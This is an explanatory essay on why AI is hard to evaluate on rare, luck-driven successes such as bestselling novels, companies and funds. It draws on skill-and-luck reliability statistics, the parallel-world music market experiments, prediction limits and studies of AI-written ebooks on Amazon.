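# Measuring AI on rare, luck-driven achievements: bestsellers, companies and investments

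## What makes rare achievements hard to score

Most AI evaluations score systems on tasks that many people can do, such as fixing a software bug or answering a chemistry question. But people now also ask whether AI can write a bestseller, build a company or beat the stock market. Few humans ever do any of these, the results take months or years to arrive, and chance plays a large part in them. One success therefore doesn't establish that a system has the capability, meaning that it can reliably do the thing under stated conditions.

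AI is usually measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked. A program compares a model's answers with a key, and the score is the share of correct answers. Evaluators compare that score with a human baseline, the score that people reach on the same task under the same conditions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an essay from a research institute that builds benchmarks, describes typical tasks as text-only, easy to grade, and possible for expert humans to complete in several hours.

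A bestseller lacks nearly everything a benchmark needs. A novel has no answer key, and its outcome, the real-world result that matters in the end, is the number of copies sold, which may not be known until a year or more after the writing. A company produces a score, in profit or in the price a buyer pays for it, but each company has different customers, staff and timing, so no two founders take the same test. A fund seems closest to a benchmark because market prices provide a new score every day, but a thousand daily returns from one strategy in one rising market are more like a single long task than a thousand separate short ones.

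### Five difficulties

The first difficulty is the low base rate, the share of all attempts that succeed. If one novel in a thousand becomes a bestseller, a test with fifty novels will most probably record no success for anyone, good or bad. Success is also very uneven among those who succeed. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the startup investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of the total market value. Among bestselling authors, the top 1% stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times longer than the median author. An average over a sample of companies therefore depends mostly on whether the sample happens to include one of the largest.

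Luck would make successes hard to score even if they were common. Two equally good books can sell very differently because one came out in the same week as a celebrity memoir. Early popularity also attracts more popularity, so a small accident at the start can grow into a large gap in sales. Sociologists call this process cumulative advantage, and a well-known experiment with parallel music markets measured it directly.

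Differences in taste also make scoring hard. Readers disagree about a novel even when luck plays no part, and repeating the test doesn't settle the disagreement. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), for example, researcher Anson Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write one of his own past newsletter articles, gave it around forty comments over two rounds, and still preferred to start again from scratch. Some of his objections were to factual errors, but others were to stilted prose and terms not explained to his liking, which a different editor might have accepted. Using more judges would even out such differences, but the evaluator would first have to decide whose taste counts, because a prize jury and the buyers of airport thrillers will rank the same ten books differently.

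Delay is also a problem, because models change faster than outcomes arrive. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that developers release models at a pace that is hard to keep up with, and that labour-intensive tests cannot cover them all. If evaluators wait for a company to turn a profit, their results will describe a model that nobody uses any more. They therefore replace the outcome with an early measure, such as a reader's rating of a story or an investor's opinion of a business plan. Early measures avoid the wait but can mislead, since readers may like a story that few people would buy.

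Finally, rare achievements lack a usable human baseline. An evaluator can pay chemists to sit an exam but cannot pay a hundred people to each write a bestseller. The average human success rate is also close to zero. If one novelist in a thousand succeeds, a system that fails 999 times in a thousand matches that rate, but this is surely not what people mean by human-level performance.

### Skill, luck and reliability

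A simple model makes the role of luck precise:

result = skill + luck

Skill is the part that stays with a person or system from one attempt to the next, and luck is the part that changes. If the two are unrelated, the spread of results (their variance, written Var) is the sum of the two spreads. Reliability, r, is the share of that spread that comes from skill:

r = Var(skill) / (Var(skill) + Var(luck))

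A single result ranks everyone correctly if r = 1 and carries no information about skill if r = 0. For values in between, an evaluator can use r to decide how far to discount a striking result. If r = 0.1 and a fund beats the average by ten points, the best estimate, assuming bell-shaped distributions, is that skill accounts for one of those points.

Repeated attempts help, because luck partly cancels out while skill does not. Over k independent attempts the variance of the average luck shrinks to Var(luck)/k, and putting that into the definition gives the reliability of the average:

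kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published this formula in 1910 for use with mental tests. For r = 0.1 and ten attempts, it gives 1 / 1.9, or about 0.53. So skill would explain roughly half of the differences in averages taken over ten novels or ten companies. Reaching 0.8 would take 36 attempts. An evaluator can restart a simulated company that many times, but few people start even ten real companies.

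The formula also assumes that luck is independent from one attempt to the next. A novelist with one hit gets a larger print run and more reviews for the next book, so luck with the first book helps the second sell and looks like skill.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) measured r for AI agents, language models that act through tools over many steps towards a goal. They gave agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images, and ran every configuration (a particular model, set of instructions and time limit) five times. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished the task on some runs but not others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and the rest came from rerunning the same configuration. With r = 0.46, the formula gives about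 0.81 for five runs, which fits their finding that about five runs are enough, on average, to tell configurations apart. These tasks had a correct answer and a time limit of at most twenty minutes. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also criticises current practice, arguing that one accuracy figure from one run cannot separate real improvement from lucky sampling.

However, a task's reliability varies with who is taking part, because the more alike the competitors are, the more their order depends on luck. Wiedmann and colleagues found that configurations explained only 6.9% of the variance among genuine attempts on a set of multiple-choice astronomy questions, where nearly every agent relied on the same specialist model.

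*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) estimates the role of luck in real authors' careers, using data on about 6.6 million books by 2.1 million authors from the reading site Goodreads. It measures a book's impact by the number of ratings the book received, and models impact as the product of Q, which stays constant for an author, and p, a random number drawn anew for each book. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives the skill-and-luck model. Luck accounted for 54.6% of the variance, so r for a single book is about 0.45.

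That is much higher than 0.1, but it isn't the reliability of writing talent, because Q includes everything that stays with an author, such as a famous name or a publisher with a large budget. *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020), a reply, points to the low correlation between fame and quality and concludes that a high Q probably reflects marketing ability. The data also cover authors from the unknown to the very famous. The range of skill is narrower among competent manuscripts on one editor's desk, so r must be lower there.

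The same study shows how little one hit can mean. By the number of ratings their films have on the site IMDb, Christopher Nolan has a Q of 1,719.3 and Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca*, has a Q of 4.8. On this account *Casablanca* was a lucky draw. (Or IMDb's users have simply not watched the rest of Curtiz's films, which is the trouble with using popularity today to measure a director who died in 1962.)

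### How many novels it would take

Suppose that one system writes novels that become bestsellers 2 times in 1,000 and another manages 1 in 1,000. The first is twice as good. How many novels must each of them write before an evaluator can tell? By the usual standard, the test should have no more than a 5% chance of announcing a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance (its "power") of finding one that does. The number needed from each system is approximately

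n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% error and 80% power. The first term is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.002995, and the squared difference is 0.000001. The answer is about 23,500 novels from each system, of which some 47 and 24 respectively would become bestsellers.

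The results of smaller tests depend mostly on chance. With 1,000 novels from each system, the worse one would equal or beat the better one about four times in ten. With 100 from each, there is about a 74% chance that neither would have a bestseller. A language model could perhaps write 23,500 novels quickly, but that is more than publishers could release or the public could read.

Larger differences are easier to detect. When the comparison is with a system that succeeds 10 times in 1,000, the test needs only about 1,060 novels from each side. Even a single bestseller is some evidence if somebody counted the attempts. If a system wrote only one book and it became a bestseller, the system's success rate is probably well above one in a thousand, whereas one bestseller from five thousand books suggests a rate below that. A forecast of when the first AI-written bestseller will appear is about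 the luckiest of a very large number of attempts, so even a correct forecast would be little evidence of how well a typical AI novel does.

### The people who succeeded

Famous authors, founders and investors are a poor substitute for the missing human baseline because they are known for having succeeded. Suppose one writer in ten has twice the others' chance of a bestseller. Only about 18% of bestselling authors would come from that gifted tenth (0.1 × 2, divided by 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1), and the other 82% would be ordinary writers who were lucky.

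Those who survive many rounds of selection are not necessarily the best. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens show in *When More Selection is Worse* that the average skill of survivors can rise at first and later fall, even in a simple model where each period's performance is skill plus noise.

Comparing all of one side's attempts with only the other side's successes can make an AI look worse or better than it is. An evaluator who compares an average AI novel with the novels in a bookshop underrates the AI, because the bookshop sells only the human manuscripts that were published. A company that compares the best of a thousand AI trading strategies with a typical fund manager makes the AI look better than it is. A fair comparison needs to include the manuscripts that no publisher accepted and the firms that closed in their first year, but records of those are much harder to find.

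### When the graders are worse than the system

The researcher David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, raises a problem that, unlike noise, would remain even with unlimited attempts: human graders can no longer rank systems once the systems are better than the graders.

Manheim uses chess as an example. In 1970, an evaluator could have asked grandmasters to grade the moves of a program such as Mac Hack VI, which played decently but could not compete with them. This method would have worked for decades. It would have begun to fail by the late 1990s, because grandmasters don't always play the winning move, and a decade later the grades would have been meaningless. A grandmaster who disagrees with a far stronger engine is usually wrong, but the engine would still be marked down. Chess never had this problem because engines play each other and are ranked by the results.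 Manheim says such contests are how we know that engines did not pull far ahead of the best humans until about a decade after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

Most fields have no such contest. If a system finds a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one, the finding counts as an error. Somebody could check a year later whether the patient fell ill, but Manheim doubts that anyone would. The problem is worse with treatments, because doctors would reject the strange advice and nobody would learn whether it worked.

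Manheim's ceiling largely carries over to firms. An investor reading a business plan is in the grandmaster's position, because a plan that looks foolish may be foolish or may be beyond the investor's understanding. The ceiling applies less to books, because readers' response is itself the outcome, and people can prefer a better novel without being able to write one. It applies to an editor who predicts what the public will like, and perhaps to a critic looking for merit that most readers miss, but hardly to a count of buyers. The meaning of "better" is also less settled than in chess. *Superhuman Isn't Well Specified* gives the example of a persuasive system that might beat every human at getting people to donate five dollars and still be worse than humans at getting them to join a monastery. Similarly, a system could excel at romance serials and fail at literary fiction, so no single rank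 would describe its ability.

Books compete directly for readers and funds for returns, but these contests can't be restarted from the same position. Two chess engines can play a thousand games, swapping colours after each one, until the luck averages out, whereas firms compete in a given market only once. One firm may then win simply because it has more money behind it.

### What benchmarks leave out

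These difficulties also affect which tasks evaluators choose. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on the website LessWrong, calls tasks "fuzzy" to the extent that they are hard to evaluate, and argues that benchmarks such as HCAST, a collection of software tasks, contain too few fuzzy ones. If AI is worse at fuzzy tasks than at tasks that are easy to evaluate, scores on the easy-to-evaluate tasks overstate what it can do in long real-world projects.

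There are reasons to think that AI is worse at achievements that are hard to score. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, observe that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train on. They add that many solutions to SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, pass the automatic tests but would be rejected by the software's maintainers. Ho's essay for Epoch AI compares benchmarking to searching under the streetlight. His main example is GDPval, an expensive OpenAI benchmark of realistic office tasks. Models matched industry experts on it, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted as of February 2026. Firms can be slow to adopt a tool that works, however, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks.

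Benchmarks can also understate ability, and Kapoor and colleagues list several ways this happens. An agent may fail because a website required it to prove it was human, or because nobody would pay to repeat a long run several hundred times. The undersampling argument gives a plausible direction for the error on fuzzy work, but not its size.

Evaluators have responded by dropping parts of the usual benchmark design. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast with two of the institute's benchmark builders, distinguishes scoring by an algorithm, by a model judge (a language model that grades other systems' output) and by people. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, has doubts about model judges. He prefers to use judging that people already do for each other. For example, the official graders of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the rules they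 used for students, and he suggests entering AI stories in short-story contests. This approach removes the need for an answer key and most of the delay. However, the results still depend on the jury's taste, and a contest with one winner still has a low base rate.

Another response is to test the real task and accept a tiny sample. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) highlights a real café that an AI agent owns and operates, and predicts more tests of this kind, perhaps as repeated case studies. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which it did for about $1,000 with one avoidable human intervention. They concede that results may vary more between runs of one agent than between agents, so such tests cannot rank systems, and they value them mainly as early warnings. That seems right for the app, because nobody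 gets through Apple's forms and review by accident, so one success shows that an agent can do it. One bestseller is weaker evidence. If an evaluator must decide which of the two novel-writing systems above produced a given book, learning that the book became a bestseller only moves the odds from even to two to one.

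## Song markets run eight times over: how much of a hit is luck

Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book before it sold millions of copies. Sales figures can't show whether the publishers misjudged the book or it was lucky, because it came out only once. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, explain that finding out would require rewinding the world to the day of publication and letting history run again several times. If the book became a hit in every version, its success came from the book itself, but if it became a hit in only some of them, chance played a part.

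Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a small music market and ran eight copies of it side by side, which nobody can do with the market for a real novel.

### The eight worlds

The market was a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs, rate them and download the ones they liked for free. The researchers wanted unknown music so that participants would have no prior opinion of it. They drew about 200 bands at random from a music-hosting site, removed those that toured widely or already had a following, and asked the rest for a song. Two people who worked in popular music recognised none of the bands. The researchers also invented a band, Peter on Fire, and about 15% of participants claimed to have at least heard of it, so asking participants which bands they knew was a less useful check.

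The 14,341 participants were mostly young Americans who came from a website for teenagers. The experiment's own website randomly assigned a fifth of them to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. It split the rest equally among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The worlds had the same songs and the same kind of visitors, so differences between them could come only from chance and from how later visitors reacted to earlier ones.

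Salganik and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment, each with about 700 people per world and 1,400 in the independent group. The first version showed the songs in a grid in random order, with download counts beside them. The second showed them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. Visitors to the worlds had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song in the first version and almost a 50% chance in the second. For a mid-ranked song, the chance fell from about 7% to 5%.

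The researchers measured a song's success by its market share, m, which is its fraction of all downloads in a world. For inequality they used the Gini coefficient, which economists also use for incomes. Since the shares add up to one, it simplifies to

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S)

where S is the number of songs and the sums run over every pair of songs i and j. G is 0 if all songs have equal shares and close to 1 if one song takes everything.

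Their measure of unpredictability compares worlds instead of songs. For song i it is

uᵢ = average of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k

The eight worlds form 28 pairs. If a song gets 2% of downloads in one world and 6% in another, that pair contributes a difference of four percentage points. The average of uᵢ over all 48 songs is the market's unpredictability. Two groups of a few hundred people who knew nothing about each other would also differ slightly by chance, so the researchers split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and used the difference between the halves as a baseline.

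Seeing other people's choices made success more unequal. In the first version, G was 0.24 in the independent group and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the worlds. In the second, it was 0.19 in the independent group and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the worlds, so every world in the second version was more unequal than any in the first. Success also became less predictable. In both versions, a song's share differed more between worlds than between halves of the independent group. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the second version, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

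Cumulative advantage would produce these results, since early downloads led more people to try a song. But the best songs, meaning those most popular in the independent group, still rarely did poorly, and the worst rarely did well. Almost any result was possible for the songs in between. Failure was easier to predict than success, and the best songs had the least predictable market shares, because a good song could become either a modest success or a runaway hit.

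Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds and found a correlation of 0.93 between the averages from the two versions. Working backwards from that correlation with the reliability formula for eight attempts gives a reliability of about 0.62 for the ranking in one world. So a single run of this market ordered the songs fairly well, though less reliably than the average of eight. The estimate applies only to ranks, whereas a hit is a song with an exceptional market share.

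### What independent choices measure

To say that a good song was unlucky, the researchers had to measure how good it was separately from its success, so they used its market share in the independent group. The 2006 paper calls this "quality", but Salganik and Watts later preferred "appeal", because popularity among people who choose alone is not the same as artistic merit.

Random assignment ensures that the independent group had the same tastes, on average, as the visitors to the worlds. But a song's appeal depended on its title as well as its music, because people chose what to play from a list of names and at least half of them played no more than one song. Appeal is also a noisy measure, since the independent group in the first version made only 1,578 downloads, or about 33 per song, and chance alone would shift a typical count that small by roughly 17%. Some of the apparent gap between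 appeal and success therefore comes from error in measuring appeal.

Appeal also depends on who is listening. Salganik and Watts repeated the second version with 2,930 people who were older and more international. Inequality in the worlds was similar, but different songs succeeded, and the correlation between the two audiences' independent choices was only 0.37. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds with the younger audience but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of the new experiment.

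The same paper estimates how much a record executive could learn from testing songs in advance. Suppose the executive uses the shares from the independent group as a forecast for a world in the second version. The total error is 0.65, compared with 0.77 for assuming that all 48 songs will do equally well, an improvement of only 16%. With the older audience the improvement was 38%, perhaps because these people listened to twice as many songs and so were less likely to miss the good ones. A song's success in a world with the *other* audience was almost useless as a forecast, reducing the error by 2% in one direction and increasing it by 3% in the other.

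The 16% probably understates the value of testing, because popular songs took larger shares in the worlds than in the independent group and the forecast didn't allow for this. An executive who knew that markets widen the gaps between songs could correct for it. The result for the other audience is harder to discount, and it suggests that a hit with one set of readers may not be good evidence about readers in general.

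### Turning the ranking upside down

If seeing that a song is popular makes people more likely to download it, false popularity should sometimes become real. Salganik and Watts tested this in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), with 12,207 participants. They inverted the true popularity ranking, so that unpopular songs appeared popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. The inversion also weakened the correlation between appeal and popularity and reduced total downloads, presumably because people spent their time on songs they didn't like.

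*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, an article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, describes how such a recovery could happen. Many people follow the crowd, but a substantial number ignore it and choose the best option. Their choices give others a reason to choose it too, so it gains ground and may eventually take the lead. This can happen only if people come across that option. A visitor can look through 48 songs in a minute, but a year's new novels are too many for anyone to look through, so an excellent book with no readers may never start to recover.

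Early success is therefore a poor measure of ability, even though it predicts later success well. A publisher can create early success with advertising, and so could a company that wanted its AI system to have a bestseller. In Northeastern University's *Scientists decode what makes a New York Times bestseller*, the network scientist Albert-László Barabási says that virtually all books on the *New York Times* list build their momentum from the first week.

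### A ceiling on prediction

When a forecast of success fails, the forecaster may have lacked some information, or the outcome may have been partly random. More data would help in the first case but not in the second. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, separate the two with a simple model. Let S be success and let Q be skill, by which they mean everything stable about a work and its maker that affects success. The fraction of variance that remains when skill is known perfectly is

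F = E[Var(S | Q)] / Var(S) = 1 − R²

The numerator of F is the average variance in outcomes among works of the same skill, and the denominator is the variance among all works. R² is the share of the variance that a predictor explains, and its ceiling here is 1 − F, the most that any predictor could explain from what exists before release. If the variance among works of equal skill is 40% of the variance among all works, F is 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.6. A real predictor will score lower because it has only partial information about skill. Better data can raise its score, but not above the ceiling.

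Nobody can observe Q, so the ceiling has to be estimated indirectly. Martin and colleagues first tried to predict, as accurately as they could, how many times a Twitter post would be reposted. Their data covered 852 million posts made by 51 million users in February 2015, each with a link to a popular website. They trained an algorithm on the first three weeks of the month and tested it on the last. Information about the content, including how well the same link had done before, explained less than 5% of the variance. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, explained close to 20%. Adding the user's past success brought R² to 0.42, or 0.48 for posts with complete information, and further additions made little difference.

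Martin and colleagues infer that much of the unexplained half is luck, but this doesn't quite follow because their description of content was crude (the website, the subject category, the topic and so on). A person or a current language model reading the actual post would have more to go on. The link's past record should have captured much of the content's appeal, though, and it was of little use. The safest conclusion is that the ceiling for these posts is at least 0.48.

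They then used a simulation to estimate an upper limit on how much any forecast could explain. They built an artificial network of 7 million users in which posts spread like an infection. They defined a post's quality as the average number of new people each person passes it on to. Because they could start the same post from the same user 1,000 times, they could measure luck directly. When all posts had the same quality, perfect knowledge of the starting user explained about 93% of the variance. When quality averaged 0.2 and varied by just 15% around that average, the limit fell to 60%, even for a forecaster who knew the exact quality of every post.

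In a spreading process, the effect of luck grows with quality. A dull post always stops early, whereas a good one may stop after three people or reach thousands. By contrast, in the simple sum of skill and luck, larger differences in skill make results more predictable. The music market resembled the spreading process, in that the best songs had the least predictable market shares. The exact percentages depend on the simulated network, which leaves out advertising, critics and competition between posts.

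### Can anyone predict a bestseller?

There is also some evidence that sales can be predicted. In *Success in books*, Wang, Yucesoy and colleagues (2019) predicted the first-year sales of 9,702 American hardcovers from 2015, using only information available before publication. Their algorithm compared a new book with each book in a training set, predicted which would sell more, and combined these predictions to place the new book in the sales ranking. Its AUC, a measure for which 0.5 means a random order and 1 a perfect one, was 0.88 for fiction and 0.86 for nonfiction.

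These are high scores, but AUC can make a predictor look better than it is. Hofman, Sharma and Watts show this with the Twitter data in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*. A researcher could call the same simple model "extremely accurate" or report that it left 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the measure and which posts were included. The book algorithm also made very large errors. It predicted sales of about 1,500 for Paula Hawkins's *The Girl on the Train*, which sold 1.3 million copies. It predicted 14,000 for *The Marriage Season*, whose author had already sold more than a million books, but the book sold about 110.

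The most useful predictor was the imprint, the division of a publishing house that publishes the book, followed by the author's earlier sales and public visibility. Genre, topic and month of publication mattered much less. The algorithm therefore mostly predicts that well-known authors at strong imprints will sell well, so it is little help in judging what an unknown writer (or a language model) could achieve by writing a better book. Some of the imprint's influence may reflect quality, since the best imprints can choose the best manuscripts, but it isn't possible to separate this from marketing with the available data.

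da Silva, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Using full-text content to characterize and identify best seller books*, used nothing but the text. They took 110 books from the *Publishers Weekly* bestseller lists of 1895 to 1923 and 109 others from the same years, with only one book per author so that an algorithm could not simply learn to recognise a writer's style. Their best method counted how often each word occurred and was right 75% of the time. Evidently the words on the page carry some information about success, at least for books that are a century old.

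However, half of the books in that test were bestsellers. According to Wang and colleagues, more than three million books came out in the United States in 2015. About 4,000 new titles sold over 1,000 copies within a year, and about 500 became *New York Times* bestsellers, a base rate of about 1 in 6,000. If the word-counting method were still right 75% of the time for both bestsellers and other books, it would pick out about 1,500 of every 6,000 books, with a three-in-four chance of including the one bestseller. Each book it picked would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a bestseller, which is three times the base rate but not much help to a publisher. The sales study avoids equal classes but has a related weakness, because its books came from lists of each month's top 10,000 sellers rather than from the full three million.

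### How often a perfect writer would fail

Suppose an AI writer's skill is as rare among writers as bestsellers are among books, so that only one writer in 6,000 is as good. Suppose also that r is 0.45 for a single book, as Janosov and colleagues' Goodreads data imply, and that skill and luck both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale. Then about one in 18 of the AI's books would be a bestseller, and fewer than one in a thousand would sell worse than the median book.

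This fits the song experiments, where the best songs rarely did badly but often failed to become hits. It also shows that "flop" needs a careful definition. Missing the bestseller list is almost no evidence against a novel's writer, but selling worse than half of all books despite normal publicity is strong evidence.

A hit is better evidence about a writer's skill than a miss, but still weaker than it seems. Under the same assumptions, if a book only just reaches the list, the best estimate of its writer's skill level is about one in 120, which is good but far from unique.

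r is probably lower than 0.45 for the text alone, without the author's fame and publisher. If it were 0.2, the same exceptional writer would need about 75 books for each bestseller. All these figures are based on the range of human ability, so a system whose novels appealed to readers far more than any human's would fail less often.

### The price of running several worlds

An evaluator could run the song experiment with AI-written work fairly quickly, since the two original versions took 69 and 83 days. The main cost would be recruiting participants. Salganik and Watts attracted volunteers by offering free music, but they calculated that paying $8 to each of the 17,271 participants in their three experiments would have cost about $138,000. At that rate, one version with eight worlds and an independent group would cost about $58,000. American consumer prices have risen by roughly half since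 2009, so the same experiment might cost nearly $90,000 today.

Running the experiment with novels would cost far more because they take hours to read. Paying 7,000 people $15 an hour to spend eight hours each on one novel would cost $840,000. With 48 novels, each would have only about 15 readers per world. With ten novels, each would have 70 readers per world for the same total cost. Using half-hour samples would reduce the cost to about $53,000, but the experiment would then measure the appeal of opening chapters rather than whole novels.

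Some questions can be answered without paying anyone. Salganik's project page *musiclab* links to the anonymised data from all the music experiments, which researchers can use to simulate markets with, say, 48,000 songs instead of 48. An evaluator who wants to measure how good a system's writing is, rather than how well it would sell, needs only the independent group, which made up a fifth of the participants.

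## AI-written books on the real market

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues have asked AI researchers three times when AI will be able to write a bestseller. In the two latest surveys, the task was to write a novel or short story "good enough to make it to the New ...". A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get an AI to do it within a year, even if no lab chooses to.

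Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' forecasts for when AI will write a bestselling book moved at least sixteen years earlier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AI a 50% chance of doing so by 2049. That survey had 352 respondents, but each task went to a random subset of them that could be as small as 24 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents and about 250 estimates for each task, the 50% date was 2033 at the latest. The 2022 forecast was in between. Among respondents who named the years themselves, the expected wait for a bestseller shrank by about six years between the 2022 survey, which preceded ChatGPT's release, and the 2023 survey, which followed it. The wait shrank less for every other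 task.

All these dates depend on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents named a year for a given probability, and the other half gave a probability for a given year. In 2023, the expected wait for AI that outperforms people at every task was 17 years with the first method and 34 with the second.

### Good enough, or on the list

An AI could pass this milestone without publishing anything, because the survey asks only what a lab could achieve. Even a place on the list wouldn't prove that the writing was good enough. The list ranks books by the week, and a quarter of listed books drop out after a single week, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is how big data can predict the next best-seller* (2018). Advertising can concentrate a book's sales in its first week, and a celebrity could probably get an AI-written novel onto the list by putting their name on the cover.

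The wording also leaves open how much a person may help. Several tasks that Grace and colleagues added in 2023, such as building a payment website, require the AI to work "without more input from humans", but the bestseller task has no such condition. A novel might count even if a person planned the plot, picked the best of twenty drafts and rewrote the ending. Most commercial AI fiction is probably produced this way, though few people would call that an AI writing a bestseller.

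Forecasters on the website Metaculus have considered the simpler question of whether such a book will be listed. In *Will a book written by a language model make the NY Times* (2020), the combined forecast of 270 people was at one point a 52% chance of this happening before 2030. In *When will the first AI-generated book be on the New York Times* (2022), the median answer was October 2029, with a range from 2027 to 2035. Answering these questions doesn't require judging the book's quality, but somebody still has to find out who or what wrote it.

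The bestseller list can't show whether an AI has already written a bestseller. Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text but doesn't tell customers, and many authors and publishers prefer not to disclose it themselves. The best public evidence comes from researchers who ran detection software on thousands of Amazon ebooks and looked at how they sold.

### Fourteen thousand self-published novels

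Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied self-published genre fiction, about 60% of it romance, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They removed titles that had hardly sold, drew a random sample of the rest, and ended up with 14,419 books. One of the five largest publishers gave them daily sales up to June 2026. They obtained the full text of each book and ran it through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector that divides a text into passages and labels each one as human-written or not. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text.

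The researchers then grouped the books by the share of passages that Pangram flagged. The table shows each group's sales, including advance orders, up to 90 days after release.

| Passages flagged as AI | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with more than 25% AI text ("AI-heavy" from here on) sold, on average, about 53% as many copies as books with none. The difference was larger among the most successful books. About 2.7% of AI-heavy books reached the top 5% of sellers, compared with 6.2% of books with no AI text. AI-heavy books made up 10% of that top group, and books with no AI text made up 73%.

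The 25% cutoff is arbitrary, but the researchers tried others and found the same pattern. Books with more than 10% AI text sold about 65% as many copies as the average book in the sample, and those with more than 50% sold about 53% as many. The true gap may be wider, because the researchers left out books that hardly sold. If AI-heavy books are more likely to sell so poorly, leaving those out raises the AI-heavy average the most.

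AI-heavy books' share of sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to roughly 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The sample leaves out traditional publishers and every book from before 2023, so this is not their share of all novel sales. The most successful AI-heavy title sold 80,431 copies in its first twelve months and took in $643,000. Each of the top fifteen took in at least $220,000.

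For a self-published novel, 80,431 copies is a great success. Whether it is enough for a bestseller list depends on how many of the copies sold in the same week. Spread evenly over the year, the sales come to about 1,550 copies a week.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also counted rare phrases in these successful books, meaning strings of at least five words, such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture", that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Such phrases covered 41.6% of the text in the 200 highest-earning AI-heavy books, 37.2% in the 200 highest-earning books with no AI text, and 19.1% in 200 novels that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. The measure doesn't show that any book copied another. The AI-heavy bestsellers are much closer on this measure to other self-published bestsellers than to the literary novels,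 so their sales are evidence about only one kind of writing.

Sales in different years are also hard to compare, because the market has become more crowded. From 2023 to 2025, early revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven and rose only in fantasy and horror, by 35%. AI text arrived last in that genre and was least common there. The researchers conclude that AI books are taking sales from the others. Genres differ in many other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Whatever the cause, the same novel would probably have earned less in 2025 than in 2023. An evaluator who compared a 2023 model with a 2025 model by their books' sales would therefore underrate the newer one.

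### Ten million ebooks

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) covers all kinds of ebooks on Amazon, including non-fiction. The number of new titles rose from about 100,000 a month before mid-2022 to more than 300,000 by late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel ran Pangram on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books. The share with detected AI text was close to zero until the end of 2022 and passed 60% during 2025. AI use was highest in travel guides and computer books. Chakrabarty and colleagues found some AI text in only 37% of their books, probably because they left out non-fiction and unsold titles.

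Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for most books, so they used the number of customer ratings as an early measure and adjusted it for how long each book had been available. Books with AI text received 61% fewer ratings than other books of the same category and month. The gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

A gap like this could arise because AI makes books worse or because weaker authors are more likely to use it. To separate the two, Reimers and Waldfogel followed individual authors in eight narrow categories, such as world history and women detectives. In 2023, books with AI text received 89% fewer ratings than books without it. Among books by the same author, those with AI text received 35% fewer. In each year, the same-author gap was between 35% and 40% of the total gap, so most of the difference came from which authors used AI. More than 40% of the books by authors who started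 after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% for returning authors. Among returning authors, the less successful ones used it more.

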